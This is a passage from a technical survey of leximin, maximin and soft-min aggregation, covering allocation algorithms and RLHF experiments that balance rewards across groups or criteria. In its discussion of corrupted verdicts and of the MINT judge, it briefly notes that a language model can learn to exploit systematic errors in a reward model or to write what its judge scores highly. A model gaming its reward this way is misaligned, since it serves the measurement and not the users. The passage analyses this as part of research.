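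3. Fix those members at this level.
4. Repeat with the others until every member has a fixed level.

Suppose a school has 15 hours of tutoring to divide among four pupils. Ida gains 1 unit of utility per hour, but only from her first 2 hours. Jon also gains 1 per hour, but only from his first 4 hours. Mia gains 1 per hour and Tom 2 per hour, both without limit.

| Round | Hours left | Level that the remaining pupils can reach | Who cannot go higher |
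|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | Ida |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | Jon |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | Mia and Tom |

In the last round Mia takes 6 hours and Tom takes 3, and neither can gain without taking time from the other. The utilities are (2, 4, 6, 6). Maximin uses only the first round, so it ranks (2, 2, 2, 18) as equally good. The sum is highest when Tom gets all 15 hours, which gives (0, 0, 0, 30).

The power mean also does well on this problem. It gives (2, 4, 5.27, 7.46) at p = −1 and (2, 4, 5.87, 6.25) at p = −10. The limits on Ida and Jon already bind at p = −1, so lowering p further only moves time from Tom to Mia.

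The round-by-round method is exact if the set of achievable utility vectors is convex and the solver makes no errors. Convexity guarantees that each round fixes at least one member's utility. If each remaining member could individually rise above the common level while the others stayed at or above it, averaging those solutions would put all of them above it, which is impossible because the common level is already the highest possible. When utilities and constraints are linear, each step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. There are at most n rounds, and testing the remaining members one by one takes at most n more linear programs per round.

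With indivisible goods, a round may fix nobody's utility. Suppose one item can go to either of two people, giving utilities of (6, 2) or (2, 6). The highest level both can reach is 2, but either person can get 6 while the other stays at 2, so neither is fixed. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm by Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Tomasz Śliwiński that avoids this problem by fixing positions in the sorted list of utilities instead of people. It maximises the lowest utility, then the second-lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on for exactly n rounds.

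The second-lowest member can differ from one solution to another, which makes that member's utility difficult to work with directly. The algorithm therefore uses the total of the t lowest utilities. This total is at least z exactly when every group of t members has a total utility of at least z. Writing one constraint for each group would require 184,756 constraints for 20 members and t = 10, but Ogryczak and Śliwiński found an equivalent program with only 210 extra variables.

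Each round can still be hard to solve. Hartman and colleagues list divisible goods, network flows and certain lotteries among the cases solvable in polynomial time. Some combinatorial auctions and the assignment of papers to referees are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

*Dividing Good and Better Items Among Agents with Bivalued Submodular Valuations* (Cousins, Viswanathan and Zick, 2023) studies indivisible goods that each add either a smaller amount a or a larger amount b to an agent's utility. If b is a whole multiple of a, a simple procedure in which agents take turns finds a leximin allocation. The same procedure maximises a power mean if we change the rule for whose turn is next. If b is not a whole multiple of a, finding a leximin allocation can be intractable.

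Lotteries make some of these problems easier. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) proves that a routine for maximising the sum of utilities is enough to compute a leximin-optimal lottery in polynomial time. If the routine guarantees only a fraction of the best sum, the lottery is approximately leximin-optimal with the same fraction. This suggests that developers could reuse software built for the utilitarian sum if they accept randomisation and judge fairness by expected utilities.

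### How errors carry over to later rounds

A small solver error can keep the method in rounds from ever finishing. Hartman and colleagues give the example of dividing one unit between two people, where the right level is 0.5 each. If the solver returns 0.49, each person can still rise to 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the round fixes nobody's level.

Fixing positions avoids this, because the number of rounds is set in advance. Hartman and colleagues prove that if each round achieves at least a fraction c of its best possible value, the result is approximately leximin-optimal with the fraction c²/(1 − c + c²), however many members there are. For c = 0.9 this is 0.89, which means that no other option does at least as well in all the lower positions and beats the result by more than a factor of 1/0.89 in the next one. If the solver succeeds only with some probability, more rounds make it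 less likely that all of them succeed. With 100 rounds and a 99 per cent chance of success in each, that probability is only 37 per cent, unless we repeat the rounds and keep the best results.

An approximately optimal result can be far from the exact one. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) shows this for classifiers that serve several demographic groups. Suppose one classifier is right for 50, 50 and 100 per cent of the people in three groups, and another for 49.8, 100 and 50 per cent. We may also choose between them at random for each person. Leximin always uses the first classifier. If we underestimate the best minimum as 49.9 per cent, the later rounds use each classifier half the time, which gives 49.9, 75 and 75 per cent. An error of 0.1 percentage points has moved 25 points from the third group to the second. If the second classifier's 49.8 were closer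 to 50, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

Accuracy measured on a sample always contains some error, so Diana and colleagues compare each later round with what is achievable given the slack in earlier rounds, not with the exact leximin values. They prove that if the sample includes enough people from every group, a classifier that is approximately leximin-optimal in this sense on the sample is very likely to be approximately leximin-optimal in the population too.

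Abernethy and colleagues call a set stable if the rounds end as close as we like to the leximin optimum once the errors are small enough. Every convex polytope (a set with flat sides and finitely many corners) is stable, including the set of mixtures of the two classifiers, but the errors may have to be very small. Convex sets with curved sides can be unstable. In one of their examples, the leximin optimum is (0, 0, 1), but any error, however small, can lead the rounds to a point where the highest utility is only 0.75.

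Stability also guarantees that the best soft-min options approach the leximin optimum. Replacing the soft-min with the round-by-round method therefore avoids the numerical problems of extreme parameters, but it doesn't remove the sensitivity of leximin itself.

### Group size, noise and the differences that matter

Measurement error is a strong reason to prefer a finite parameter to the pure minimum. Suppose 100 people all have a true reward of 5, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest measured reward will be about 2.5 on average, and whoever has it will appear worst off only because of measurement error. With 10 people, the lowest will be about 3.5 on average. The soft-min with α = −1 gives about 4.5 for the group of 100 and distributes weight across many people.

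Montero and colleagues tested a similar problem by randomly reversing the verdicts on one scoring criterion half the time, which made those verdicts worthless. The pure minimum gave this criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and their soft-min gave it 1.2 times an equal share.

When a group is large and its rewards are noisy, no choice of α both guarantees a nearly optimal minimum and limits the effect of noise. The guarantee requires a more negative α as the group grows, but a more negative α makes the result depend more on whose measurement happens to be too low. More data about each person reduces the noise, which makes a more negative α safer to use. Without more data, a less negative α is probably better, even though its guarantee for the worst-off is weak.

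A finite parameter can give exact leximin when the group is small and the scores are coarse. For five people and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, α = −1.7 is enough, and double precision is easily adequate for the calculation.

The pure minimum has no parameter to tune, and it works well when there are only a few requirements, each is measured precisely, and the system can always improve on them. It fails when one requirement cannot be met. For example, if no response to a prompt can satisfy one yes-or-no criterion, every response has a minimum of 0, and the other criteria have no effect on training for that prompt.

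The round-by-round method is the best choice when small differences matter, the utilities are known accurately and the solver is reliable, as in dividing network capacity or a budget. It takes a lot of computation for trained models, because each round may require a new training run with the earlier levels as constraints. Developers can stop after two or three rounds and then maximise the sum of utilities without letting anyone fall below the levels already secured. Diana and colleagues mention earlier work on classifiers that stopped after the first round and used overall accuracy to choose among the solutions that were best for the worst-off group.

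## Experiments comparing average, soft-min and minimum rewards

When utilities are known, an experiment can measure how much each rule helps the worst-off and how much everyone else loses. With language models, developers first have to learn the rewards from people's choices or get scores from another model. Errors in these rewards can affect the results as much as the choice of rule does.

### The trade-off with known utilities

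Rahmattalabi and colleagues measured the whole trade-off between total reach and equality across communities in a study of landslide warnings in Sitka, Alaska. Their simulation computes the share of each community that a plan would reach, so they did not have to learn any rewards. They compared total reach, the power mean with parameters down to −9, and maximin, for budgets that cover 2 to 10 per cent of the population. For each plan they recorded the gap between the best-informed and worst-informed communities, and the loss in total reach compared with the plan that maximises the total.

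Across the settings tested, the power mean reduced the gap from 26 to 4 percentage points, while the loss in total reach rose from 5 to 36 per cent. With maximin, the loss exceeded 40 per cent at some budgets. Fairness reduced total reach less when the budget was larger. Part of maximin's extra loss may be due to the different approximate algorithm the experiments used for it.

Their maximin baseline looks for the largest total among the plans that do best for the worst-informed community, so it breaks ties by the total and not by the second-lowest utility. They do not compute a leximin plan for comparison.

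A further simulation varied the connectedness of one of three equally large communities. The gap and the cost of fairness were smallest when this community was about as well connected as the second-best one, and rose when it was more isolated or better connected. Differences in connectedness changed the cost of fairness by up to 25 percentage points, while differences in community size changed it by less than 4. The larger effect of connectedness makes sense because each briefing in a poorly connected community reaches few other people.

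The gap between the best-informed and worst-informed communities is an imperfect measure of these rules' effects, because it can widen even when the worst-informed community gains. In a network that Rahmattalabi and colleagues constructed, one plan reaches 30, 70 and 80 per cent of three equally large communities, and another reaches the same total number of people but 34, 60 and 86 per cent of the communities. Leximin and every power mean with a parameter below 1 rank the second plan higher, although its gap is 52 points rather than 50. The person who can inform more of the first community also has links to the third, so the best-informed community gains too.

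### Learning a separate reward for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of people who disagree about a language model's responses. The method infers who belongs to which group from people's choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats the assignment and refitting. While training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. It therefore maximizes the minimum of the groups' average rewards, with no rule for breaking ties.

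Their first test used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80 per cent preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20 per cent preferred short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while training on the minimum of the two groups' rewards produced reviews that were positive and short.

The second test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 simulated the people who compared responses. It also judged how often each trained model's answers to 50 prompts were better than the original model's. The table averages the results over the three pairs.

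| Training reward | Win rate for the first group | Win rate for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of two learned rewards | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled reward, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled reward, groups 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled reward, groups 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled reward, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The minority fares badly under the pooled reward because the reward model learns the majority's preferences. For one pair of groups, the pooled model predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices correctly when the groups were equal in size. When the first group outnumbered the second 10 to 1, it predicted 42 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained on such a reward can easily become worse for the minority than it was before training.

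These results are good evidence against pooling unequal groups, but weaker evidence for taking the minimum. Chakraborty and colleagues learned the two separate rewards from an even mix of people, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. There the second group's advantage is about 4 points, and with 50 prompts chance alone can easily move a single win rate by 7 points. The method also both separates the rewards and takes their minimum. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report training on the average of the two separate rewards, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the minimum.

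### When the worst-off group is also small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities. Although maximin gives a small group full priority, it doesn't add data from that group, and the minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank. The minority needed a share of about 20 per cent to score close to the majority.

Training on the minimum reward can be sensitive to sampling error. As with the individual rewards of Park and colleagues, the upper bound on the error in a group's learned reward is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons the group made. If the minority made 100 out of 10,000 comparisons, the bound for its reward is about ten times the bound for the majority's. An average over the whole population gives the minority's reward a weight of 1 per cent, so errors in it hardly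 affect training. But if the minority is worst off, the minimum gives its reward all the weight, so those errors affect training in full.

Training also tends to make the errors worse because it favors responses with high estimated rewards, and the model overestimates many of these rewards. The minority then seems better served than it is, and training under the minimum objective may shift to another group too early.

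Another problem is identifying the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a number of comparisons that is enough to do this. It grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how far the worst-off group is from the next, so halving Δ multiplies the number by 16. Δ is based on how widely each group's ideal policy spreads its probability over responses. Adding a constant to one group's rewards does not change this spread but can change which group has the lowest reward, so the result is useful only if the groups' baselines are already comparable.

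Their remedy, which Park and colleagues use for individuals, is to have all the reward models share the same features and give each group its own weights on them. Mukherjee and colleagues' error bound for each group depends only on the total number of comparisons. This seems too optimistic, because a group that made no comparisons would reveal nothing about its own weights, however much data the others supplied.

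The experiments tested the method on two tasks with simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also cared about length. In the other task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school maths problems. Both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority detailed, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

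| Minority's share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

All of these models use maximin, so the experiment compares ways of estimating rewards rather than ways of combining them. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained a maximin policy on the true rewards, which scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths. In the review task, errors in the separate rewards therefore lowered the minority's score by 0.218 when its share was 1 per cent and by 0.135 when it was 20 per cent.

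Sharing features helped in every review test, but in the maths task it helped only when the minority's share was 10 per cent or less. A likely reason is that a group with enough data of its own does better with a reward model that the majority's preferences do not influence. The maths scores are also erratic. With separate rewards, the minority did worse at 5 per cent than at 1 per cent, which the sampling problem cannot explain.

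### Average, minimum and adaptive weights

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared the average and the minimum directly, using separate rewards for each group under both rules. They used federated training, in which each group keeps its data private. A central server sends the model's answers to the groups, each group returns a reward for every answer, and the server combines the rewards.

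The groups were countries in one set of survey questions and US demographic groups in another. The model predicted what share of a group would choose each answer in one task and ranked the answers by popularity in the other. Since all the groups judged the same prediction, the model had to find one that suited them as well as possible. A separate model estimated each group's opinions from survey data, so no people judged the answers during training.

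The third rule in the comparison gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. It keeps a running average h_g of each group's past rewards and sets the group's weight w_g in proportion to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1). A group whose past rewards are 0.1 lower than another's therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight. The combined reward is

ln{[exp(w₁r₁) + … + exp(wₙrₙ)]/n}.

This rule differs from the similar-looking soft-min that Park and colleagues use, because its weights are all positive, whereas a soft-min needs a negative parameter. If all groups had the same past rewards, the formula would slightly favour groups with higher current rewards. The priority for badly served groups comes entirely from the weights. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the rule switches to the plain average.

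The table gives results for the survey of countries. Each cell lists the average score over all countries, then the score of the worst-served country.

| Task and model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
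| Ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| Ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |

Training on the minimum helped the worst-served country in all three ranking tests, but when Gemma and Llama predicted shares, the worst-served country did very slightly better after training on the average. In the ranking test with Llama, training on the minimum raised the lowest score by 0.014 and lowered the average by 0.075. The results for American demographic groups are also mixed. When Llama predicted shares for these groups, the lowest score was 0.811 after training on the minimum and 0.824 after training on the average.

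One explanation is that training and evaluation used different minimums. In training, Srewa and colleagues appear to take the lowest reward on each question separately, so they may use Nigeria's reward on one question and Germany's on the next. In evaluation, they average each country's results over all questions before taking the minimum. The adaptive weights are closer to the evaluation measure because they depend on each group's record over many questions.

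Adaptive weights gave the highest average score in every row of the table. This is surprising because no other rule could have achieved a higher average if training on the average had found the best possible model. The differences therefore partly reflect how well training worked under each rule. The clearest case is Qwen, whose average score for predicting shares fell from 0.730 before this stage of training to 0.726 after training on the average. Srewa and colleagues don't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so the smallest differences in the table may well be noise.

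### Soft-min over medical criteria

Developers can also combine several scores for one response by taking their average, soft-min or minimum. Montero and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these three methods. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt had 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria, and another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each response met them.

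The model produced 16 responses to each prompt. Montero and colleagues standardised the scores on each criterion across these responses, then combined each response's scores. In the soft-min runs, k rose steadily from 0.5 to 2 during training, so α fell from −0.5 to −2. Early updates were therefore close to using the average, and later ones gave more weight to each response's lowest scores. They trained five models for each aggregation rule and model size, and tested them every 50 steps on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own scoring criteria.

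The table gives the mean score at each run's best checkpoint and, after the comma, at the final one.

| Training reward | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Soft-min | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |
| Hard minimum | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
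| Weighted sum of unstandardised scores | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |

At 14B the soft-min clearly did better than the average, but its advantage over the hard minimum is less certain. The differences of 0.011 at the best checkpoint and 0.060 at the final one are each about 1.5 times their standard error, so five runs per rule are too few to rule out chance.

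Much of the soft-min's advantage comes from avoiding a collapse late in training. The 14B runs that used the average reward had final scores with a mean of 0.042 and a standard deviation of 0.084, exactly what four runs ending at zero and one ending at 0.21 would give. Stopping at the best checkpoint reduces the soft-min's lead over the average from 0.175 to 0.047, but choosing that checkpoint by its benchmark score makes every rule look somewhat better than it would in practice.

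The 7B results are less favourable to the soft-min and give little reason to prefer it to the simpler alternatives. The variance penalty did marginally better at both checkpoints, even though it can reward a response for doing worse on its best criterion. The judge's single overall score also gave a slightly better final result than the soft-min, 0.160 compared with 0.152.

Montero and colleagues also chose the schedule for k using the 7B models, with HealthBench itself as the test and one run per setting. The chosen schedule, which raised k from 0.5 to 2, peaked at 0.230 and ended at 0.204. Starting at 1 instead of 0.5 gave a peak of 0.143 and a final score of 0.000. A constant k of 5 had the highest peak, 0.241, but ended at 0.095. These erratic results suggest that luck played a large part in the choice. Over five new runs, the chosen schedule's final score averaged only 0.152. The 3B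 and 14B results are better evidence because Montero and colleagues used the same schedule for those models without adjusting it.

Another single-run comparison at 7B went back to the average, but standardised the scores and then gave important criteria more weight. This weighted average scored 0.213 at both its best and final checkpoints, ending slightly ahead of the soft-min's 0.204. Developers who know which criteria matter most may get a similar benefit by setting the weights themselves.

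HealthBench reports a total over many criteria, so a model can score higher without improving on its weakest criterion. The scores for separate aspects of the answers are more informative. After training on the average, the 7B models scored 43.1 per cent for communication and 12.3 per cent for completeness. In a single-run comparison, the soft-min raised the scores for accuracy, completeness and context awareness but lowered those for communication and instruction-following, as one would expect from a rule that gives more weight to low scores.

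The soft-min had little effect on accuracy in two other domains. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the 14B model's best score was 0.384 with the soft-min and 0.394 with the average. In the other domain, smaller models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct formatting. They learned the format faster with the soft-min than with the average, but their final accuracy was about the same. The 1.5B model reached 71.9 per cent with both rules.

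### What standardising does to the weakest criterion

Standardising changes which criterion counts as the worst. Suppose 15 of the 16 responses to a prompt meet one criterion and only one response meets another. The single failure on the first criterion gets a standardised score of about −3.9, while each of the 15 failures on the second gets about −0.26. For a response that fails both, the minimum gives all the weight to the first criterion, which most responses meet. If no response meets a criterion, all 16 get a score of zero on it, and it provides no training signal.

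The minimum of standardised scores therefore picks out unusual failures, which may not be on the criterion where the model performs worst. People might expect a rule for protecting the worst-off to focus on that criterion.

The test with randomly changed verdicts fits this explanation. Montero and colleagues ran it on the criterion position that was consistently weakest in ordinary 3B runs. The table shows how much weight that position received, with 1 meaning an equal share.

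| Change to the verdicts | Soft-min | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Reverse 25% | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Reverse 50% | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| Turn 25% of passes into failures | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Without corruption, the hard minimum gave this weak criterion slightly less than an equal share of the weight. Randomly reversing verdicts raised its weight, probably because it created differences between responses that had all received the same verdict. The soft-min limited this rise but did not prevent it.

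None of this measurably harmed the trained models. Their HealthBench scores changed by between −0.007 and +0.008, even with the hard minimum. This is encouraging for developers whose judges make random mistakes, but less informative about small groups of people. The test drew new errors for every response, so they tend to cancel out over thousands of responses. A reward model trained on too few comparisons repeats the same mistake on every response of a certain kind, and the language model can learn to exploit it. Montero and colleagues note that they did not test errors of this kind.

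### Leximin with two criteria

In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used the minimum of two scores to choose training examples. For each turn in a conversation, their model wrote eight candidate replies, and a judge model scored each from 0 to 1 for practical help and for emotional quality. They then paired the replies with the highest and lowest minimums and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher minimum. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

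When several replies had the same minimum score, Tu and colleagues broke the tie by choosing the one with the largest sum. With two scores per reply, this gives the leximin order. For example, if two replies score (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.6), the first has both the larger sum and the larger second-lowest score. Their rule is the only one in these experiments that fully follows leximin, although they describe it as selection by the minimum.

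The equivalence no longer holds with three criteria. Breaking ties by the sum would rank C = (4, 4, 12) above B = (4, 5, 6), but leximin ranks B higher because its second-lowest value is 5 rather than 4.

Tu and colleagues discarded any pair whose minimums differed by less than 0.25, so the tie-break could affect which replies entered a pair but not which of the two the model learned to prefer.

The method was tested on emotional-support conversations and price negotiations. On 406 support-conversation turns kept out of training, the lower of the two scores, practical help and emotional quality, averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to imitate human replies. The score for practical help rose from 0.53 to 0.72, and the score for emotional quality rose from 0.47 to 0.71. In the negotiations, the lower score rose to 0.657 from the original model's 0.583.

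The gains were less consistent over whole conversations with a simulated partner. Against the imitation model, the new support model kept a clear advantage for all ten turns. Against the original model, its lead in the lower score was 0.328 on the first turn but disappeared by the fifth. In the negotiations, the lead shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method helps in proportion to how unbalanced the comparison model is, and for as long as it stays unbalanced.

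These gains may not be due to leximin. Tu and colleagues did not train a model on pairs chosen by the sum of the two scores. Since both scores rose, selecting the best of eight replies by the sum might have produced much of the same improvement. The judge used to choose the training pairs also graded the results, so the model may partly have learned to write replies that this judge scores highly. The judge gave the human sellers only 0.275 for advancing the deal, far below either model's score, although they were replying in different conversations.

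### Fairness between criteria and fairness between people

Choosing the response with the highest minimum score across criteria can leave every reader worse off. Suppose two responses score (6, 6) and (9, 3) for accuracy and warmth. Maximin and leximin over the criteria both choose the first. But if one reader cares only about accuracy and another weights accuracy at 80 per cent and warmth at 20 per cent, their utilities are (6, 6) for the first response and (9, 7.8) for the second, so both would be better off with the second.

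Balanced scores across criteria can also hide unequal treatment of users. A model might average 7 for accuracy and 7 for warmth while one group of users always gets 9 on both and an equally large group always gets 5. Taking the minimum over the two criteria does not reveal this, because each score is an average over all users.

Anonymity, the axiom that swapping two members makes no difference, is plausible for people because nobody's well-being should matter more than anyone else's, but it is much less plausible for criteria. In the medical prompts, essential criteria have a weight of 1 and optional ones have a weight of 0.3. Montero and colleagues multiplied the scores by these weights before standardising them, which cancelled the weights out, so optional criteria counted as much as essential ones in their soft-min.

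The number of criteria also depends on how their writer chooses to divide them, unlike the number of people affected by a decision. Splitting accuracy into "names the right drug" and "gives the right dose" doubles its influence on a plain average and adds another score that could become the minimum.

Taking the minimum over criteria still makes sense when a response has to meet all of them. Politeness does not make up for a dangerous dose, so a sum that lets one offset the other is a poor measure of a medical answer. This argument is about usefulness and does not depend on any claim about equality. To find out whether the soft-min also makes a medical model fairer to patients, researchers would have to compare the scores of its answers across patient groups.
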